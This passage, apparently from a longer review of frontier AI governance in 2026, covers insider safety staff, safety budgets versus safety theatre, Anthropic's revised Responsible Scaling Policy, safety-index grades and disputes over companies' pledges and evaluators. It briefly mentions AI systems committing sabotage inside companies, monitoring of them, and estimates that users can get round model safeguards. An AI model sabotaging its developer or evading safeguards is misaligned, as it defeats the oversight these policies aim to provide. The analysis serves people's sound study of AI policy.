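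A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion had left partly because they distrusted the leadership, rather than because of bad safety policies. They found it very hard to know which policies a company should adopt, and thought many of those safety advocates had promoted were "mostly kayfabe", a wrestling term for keeping up a pretence. They saw the policies as useful mainly as costly signals of concern. If that is right, staff who stay and persuade the company to adopt such policies may improve its reputation more than its safety.

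Concern was more common by 2026, at least at the largest companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a July letter calling for the ability to control the pace of AI development had 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%), with staff numbers estimated from LinkedIn. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was absent. Signing a letter is much easier than building safety measures against a manager's wishes, but given these numbers, ten worried employees seems a modest assumption at three of the companies and possibly an optimistic one at xAI.

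Two Anthropic researchers left around the end of that summer. Jacob Coxon announced in September that he had resigned because AI might cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to the danger surged, helped by calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR. His *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety, and that politicians will not restrain them while outsiders cannot see what the companies are doing. Neither case is strong evidence against Shlegeris's advice, because both researchers left a company with many safety staff.

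*Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) opposes any general duty to resign. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that worried employees should quit and careful companies should stop even if others race on. Alexander preferred a global pause. If that failed, he wanted companies that take alignment seriously to have strong safety teams and as long a lead as possible, which they could spend on alignment research before releasing superintelligent AI at the last safe moment. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin 2026) replies that in practice this is the same plan that openly domineering technologists follow, which is to decide that you are the good guys and build the dangerous thing first. Alexander's plan depends on careful companies staying ahead, whereas ten people at a careless company can be useful even if they have no influence over its speed.

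### Safety budgets and safety theatre

Shlegeris returned to the question on 8 June 2026 in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In this model, a developer has a safety budget, which is the most usefulness it will give up for safety. A worried person can invent techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to give up more. The developer's sacrifices can range from adding safety measures, which reduces usefulness less, to not training or releasing a model whose risks it cannot control, which reduces it more.

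One commenter pointed out that a larger budget is not always better. Suppose safety means avoiding a catastrophe caused by the developer's own AI, and usefulness means preventing one caused by somebody else's. A perfectly reasonable developer would already balance the two correctly, and pushing it towards more safety would raise the total risk. The case for a larger budget therefore depends on real companies giving too little weight to the dangers of their own models.

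The model works well when a company negotiates with employees who understand the risks. The employees might threaten to quit, and the company might agree to changes up to a certain cost. Since the employees choose the changes, they will pick whatever reduces risk most for that cost.

It works badly when the company has to satisfy outsiders, or poorly informed staff, with different beliefs about safety. Suppose two measures cost the same, but one reduces risk four times as much and can't be checked by outsiders, while the other produces a report that an inspector can read. A company under pressure from the inspector will choose the report. Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on claims they can justify to their audience, and lawmakers must choose measures in advance that somebody can verify and that survive lobbying. Shlegeris warned that a company's motivation could be "siphoned off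 into safety theater" or spent on unrelated problems. An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum had suggested that measures companies readily accept, but which do little good, might be safetywashing.

Shlegeris did not expect a legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover to solve this, although in principle it would make companies look for the cheapest real reduction. He thought companies would impose a risk of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would find insane if they believed it. If a company's assessment put it below the legal limit, he would almost certainly think the assessment was wrong. Partly for this reason, he favoured measures that outsiders can test and that still work when the company is not very sincere about them.

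In the post, Shlegeris also revised his earlier position. He still thought that small teams using cheap techniques were reasonably likely to be an important source of risk reduction, but he was now less enthusiastic about that route and relatively keener on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He worried that looking at the problem from a company's perspective had made him think too much about what people with little influence could do. He planned to write more about this change.

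By that autumn, others were asking for far more than 3% of computing power. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) called for companies to promise a quarter of their computing power to safety once models scored 205 on the ECI, an index of general capability. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, scored 169. The 25% came from the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes on safety, which is a loose analogy, and ptd admitted that the demand looked like "a bad joke" beside plans that would hold capability research below 20% of computing power.

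It also matters where the computing power for extra safety work comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge time to catch up. Taking it from customers leaves the timetable unchanged, but doing so early still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. These figures depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves. They also assume that the company keeps to its allocation, unlike Trammell's developer, which would use the added safety to move faster.

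### Research without regulation

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that technical safety research may put the more reckless companies in the lead unless people do much more advocacy and policy work alongside it. On this argument, companies can ignore the research without regulation, and mainly cautious ones will adopt new safeguards without advocacy. Cautious companies will then develop more slowly than reckless ones, and the gap will grow because more capable companies improve faster. Another premise is that reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.

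The premise about capable companies is plausible, since a better model attracts investment and can help build its successor. But a company can lose its lead. Shlegeris observed that advances spread between companies through products, hiring, conversations and hacking.

The author considered the claim that caution slows a company down the weakest of the four, and conceded that the leading companies had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Caution can cost money, though. The American government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues, by contrast, that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Some safety work, such as training on human feedback, has made products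 more attractive, but this incentive doesn't extend to a safeguard whose main effect is to delay a release.

A reckless company is almost certainly more dangerous than a cautious one with the same model. The last premise fits SaferAI's scores of companies' frameworks, though those scores measure written promises rather than conduct. The premise is less convincing for the measures in *Ten people on the inside*, which Shlegeris designed for companies that would never adopt a demanding standard. A measure that takes almost no money or effort and disturbs nobody will not slow a cautious company much, and a reckless one has little reason to refuse it.

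The argument is therefore much stronger against expensive safeguards than against cheap ones. If only careful companies accept a long delay or give up a quarter of their computing power, they may lose the lead to a less careful one. A rule that binds everyone would remove that disadvantage. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, September 2026) reported that many AI executives believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field.

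## Commitments withdrawn and evaluators accused, 2026

Anthropic had described the previous version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic reasoned that if one company paused while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

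### What version 3.0 removed and added

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
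| Helping expert teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access, for instance inside an AI company | Publish the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much likelier |
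| Doing two years of AI progress (at the 2018–2024 pace) in one | Security research, records of all critical development work, tests of the models' behaviour, outside review | A strong argument covering hostile states, malicious staff and the AI itself |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a model at the last of these thresholds, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy doesn't cover the most likely case, in which a strong competitor has worse safety measures and there is no clear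 leader.

Anthropic replaced the pause with new duties to publish. Every three to six months it must issue a Risk Report on its public models, and on internal ones that pose significant extra risk, explaining how dangerous it thinks they are and why it went ahead. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it may change and on which it grades itself. If the risk that other companies already create is a major reason for going ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Outside review is required only when a model has reached the last threshold and the public report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

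Anthropic released four more versions by July. One in April added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, and another let the Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to disclose each redaction, but guarantees the full report to only 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It also redefines the threshold for automated AI research, for the second time since February, so that a steady overall pace of progress does not count as dramatic acceleration, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools.

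The lighter duties have not been very demanding so far. The first two goals marked complete in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* were to start some ambitious security research, which it did by choosing and starting two projects, and to write an internal report on data retention. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company probably failed to meet one of the new publication duties within weeks, although its author doubted the lapse mattered much for existential risk.

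### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) took significant responsibility for the change, which he had been urging for about a year.

Karnofsky's main complaint was that under the old policy, Anthropic stood to suffer for finding danger. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would reach thresholds that called for protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Announcing that a model had reached such a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

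This admission is easier to believe because it reflects badly on his employer. It also means that anyone reassured by Anthropic's test results was relying on people with a strong incentive to find nothing alarming.

Karnofsky also argued that one company stopping on its own would not make the world safer. In May 2025 Anthropic had switched on its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models added little to the risk of biological and chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thought that a company that paused during it would look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He thought a lone pause might be right one day, but had very little confidence that anyone could write down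 the conditions for one in advance.

Karnofsky wanted the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", which resembles Shlegeris's advice to spend a limited safety budget well. But Shlegeris's ten employees have to accept the budget their company sets, while Karnofsky was helping to write the policy of a company that sets its own budget.

Karnofsky conceded that another company could copy the new policy and publish worthless reports. He hoped outsiders would compare those reports with Anthropic's and that the embarrassment would force the company to improve. He did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this, so he saw little harm in companies admitting that they would not.

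### Whether people relied on the promise

Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, but Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the comments on his post, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. As an example, he cited an exchange in which Evan Hubinger scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Habryka had also told employees that the company could not keep out state-backed hackers and would change the standard before it had to meet it. They advised him to defer to people who knew more about security.

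Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, whom he had found clear and consistent. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

Mowshowitz argued in the first half of a two-part response that many people had relied on these promises when making important decisions. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the RSP had played some part in recruiting people worried about safety, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more. This is good evidence that staff and close observers were falsely reassured, but it consists of recollections and old arguments, and cannot show how many people would have acted differently.

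In the second half, published on 3 April, Mowshowitz judged version 3.0 as if it were a new document. The policy requires Anthropic to make a strong argument for safety but also lets it decide whether the argument is strong. He asked whether readers who trusted Anthropic to judge its own argument would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. Nothing in the policy automatically blocks a release, and he worried that the company would lose even the practical ability to pause. He also thought its plans for automated AI research missed the central danger, that AI might improve itself faster than people could control it. He approved of the new attention to sabotage, and agreed that Anthropic could write more honest Risk Reports if bad news in them did not trigger a penalty.

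Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research centre GovAI, reached a more favourable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) after a negative first reaction. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use its exemption, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, because they had already thought a pause unlikely and the exemption had always made the pledge conditional. They still wanted more unconditional pledges that would be easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals. And if no company could act alone, they thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

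Their argument is a good answer to the charge of deception, since a company that openly refuses to promise a pause misleads nobody about it. It is a weaker answer to the charge of false reassurance. Karnofsky himself says hopes for strong regulation peaked in 2023, around the time the RSP appeared. If the promise of a pause made a law seem less urgent then, the company's openness in 2026 came too late to help.

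### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

The defenders of RSPs had expected deadlines to produce protections, and at level 3 they did. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with its classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believed that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the RSP, because so many departments had to take part, including those that ran the classifiers in live products and those that dealt with customers they wrongly blocked. He was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort. Habryka was more doubtful, and guessed that about ten hours' work would still defeat any model's safeguards, though he had thought about the question for only about five hours.

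The record on security is less clear. In the month it activated level 3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the security standard had to stop. It said that the threat from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and much less from the few employees able to steal a model. Karnofsky thought the policy had strengthened security overall but perhaps drawn effort away from dull, general improvements.

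Hubinger had hoped for pauses, but Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause before any model had triggered it. Campos had warned that companies would excuse themselves by pointing to worse rivals, which is roughly the argument of version 3.0. Karnofsky now reports that laws requiring what companies already do are much easier to pass, and that no government has come close to requiring a pause. Campos had feared that standards would be lowered in this way.

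Cost largely explains which promises survived. Anthropic says that it met level 3 at reasonable cost, and it has kept those protections. It dropped the promises that might have stopped it from training new models.

### Weaker pledges elsewhere

Other companies besides Anthropic also retreated. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies, gathered up to 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Five companies also answered a survey. The experts graded the areas they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades.

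| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let others download and adapt their models. Both points are reasons for caution about the grades, but anyone can check the finding about pledges against the companies'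 published policies.

Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous winter, before it dropped its commitment to pause, and it still ranked first for safety frameworks. A reader who looks only at the ranking could easily be reassured, but the graders urged the company to restore the commitment.

A company can also keep its pledge but argue about what it means. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), Gallagher describes a case found by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cyberattack ability. The Midas Project believed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for models with this rating. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards that went with the rating,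 but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found the wording clear. Even on OpenAI's reading, the requirement depends on a test the company cannot reliably perform, so it offers much less protection than a reader of the framework would expect.

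xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, Gallagher reports, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the rule did not apply to coding models.

### The case against evaluators

One objection to relying on outside evaluators, rather than letting companies assess themselves, is that no law tells a company what to do when its model fails a test, so the company can release the model anyway. California and the EU now have laws that use safety frameworks, but companies still write most of the contents. Test results can sometimes change a company's behaviour without a law, as they did at Anthropic in May 2025, when the protections were affordable.

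Evaluations may also shift the burden of proof from the developer, who ought to show that a model is safe, to the public, who must then show that it is dangerous. Anthropic's October 2024 policy put the burden on the company, which had to make the case that a model was well short of a threshold and switched on the level 3 protections when it no longer could. Karnofsky's argument against pausing moves the burden back, because he wants the company to stop only once there is evidence of danger that would persuade other people. The objection is therefore stronger against version 3.0 of the policy, which asks developers for a strong argument mainly as a recommendation to the industry.

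Evaluators' dependence on companies for access is a harder problem. Anthropic's rules exclude reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and let reviewers publish criticism that reveals no confidential information. Karnofsky also pointed out that Anthropic could do little about an unfair review, since it would have chosen the reviewer and could not discuss secret details in public. But he acknowledged that Anthropic's employees might become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review it.

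Evaluators have spoken out despite depending on AI developers. Chris Painter of METR warned publicly that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The greater risk may be that readers who hear that outsiders tested a model are falsely reassured, because they assume the testers could have stopped its release.

### What an auditor would check

Criticism of the companies had become blunter by July. Stuart Russell, one of the graders for the Future of Life Institute's index, wrote in a comment published with it that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused the companies of racing to build superintelligence despite acknowledging its great risks.

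In Version 3.0, Anthropic answers the charge of racing with the general argument that a careful company that falls behind can no longer do leading safety research or influence other companies. This argument may justify staying in the race, but it does not make the company safe.

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The White House announced the deadline, which implements a voluntary accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month later. If those standards are demanding, auditors who can publish unfavourable findings would make false reassurance harder to sustain. Gallagher had already warned that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the framework it wrote for Californian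 law, because it had designed that framework to be easy to satisfy.
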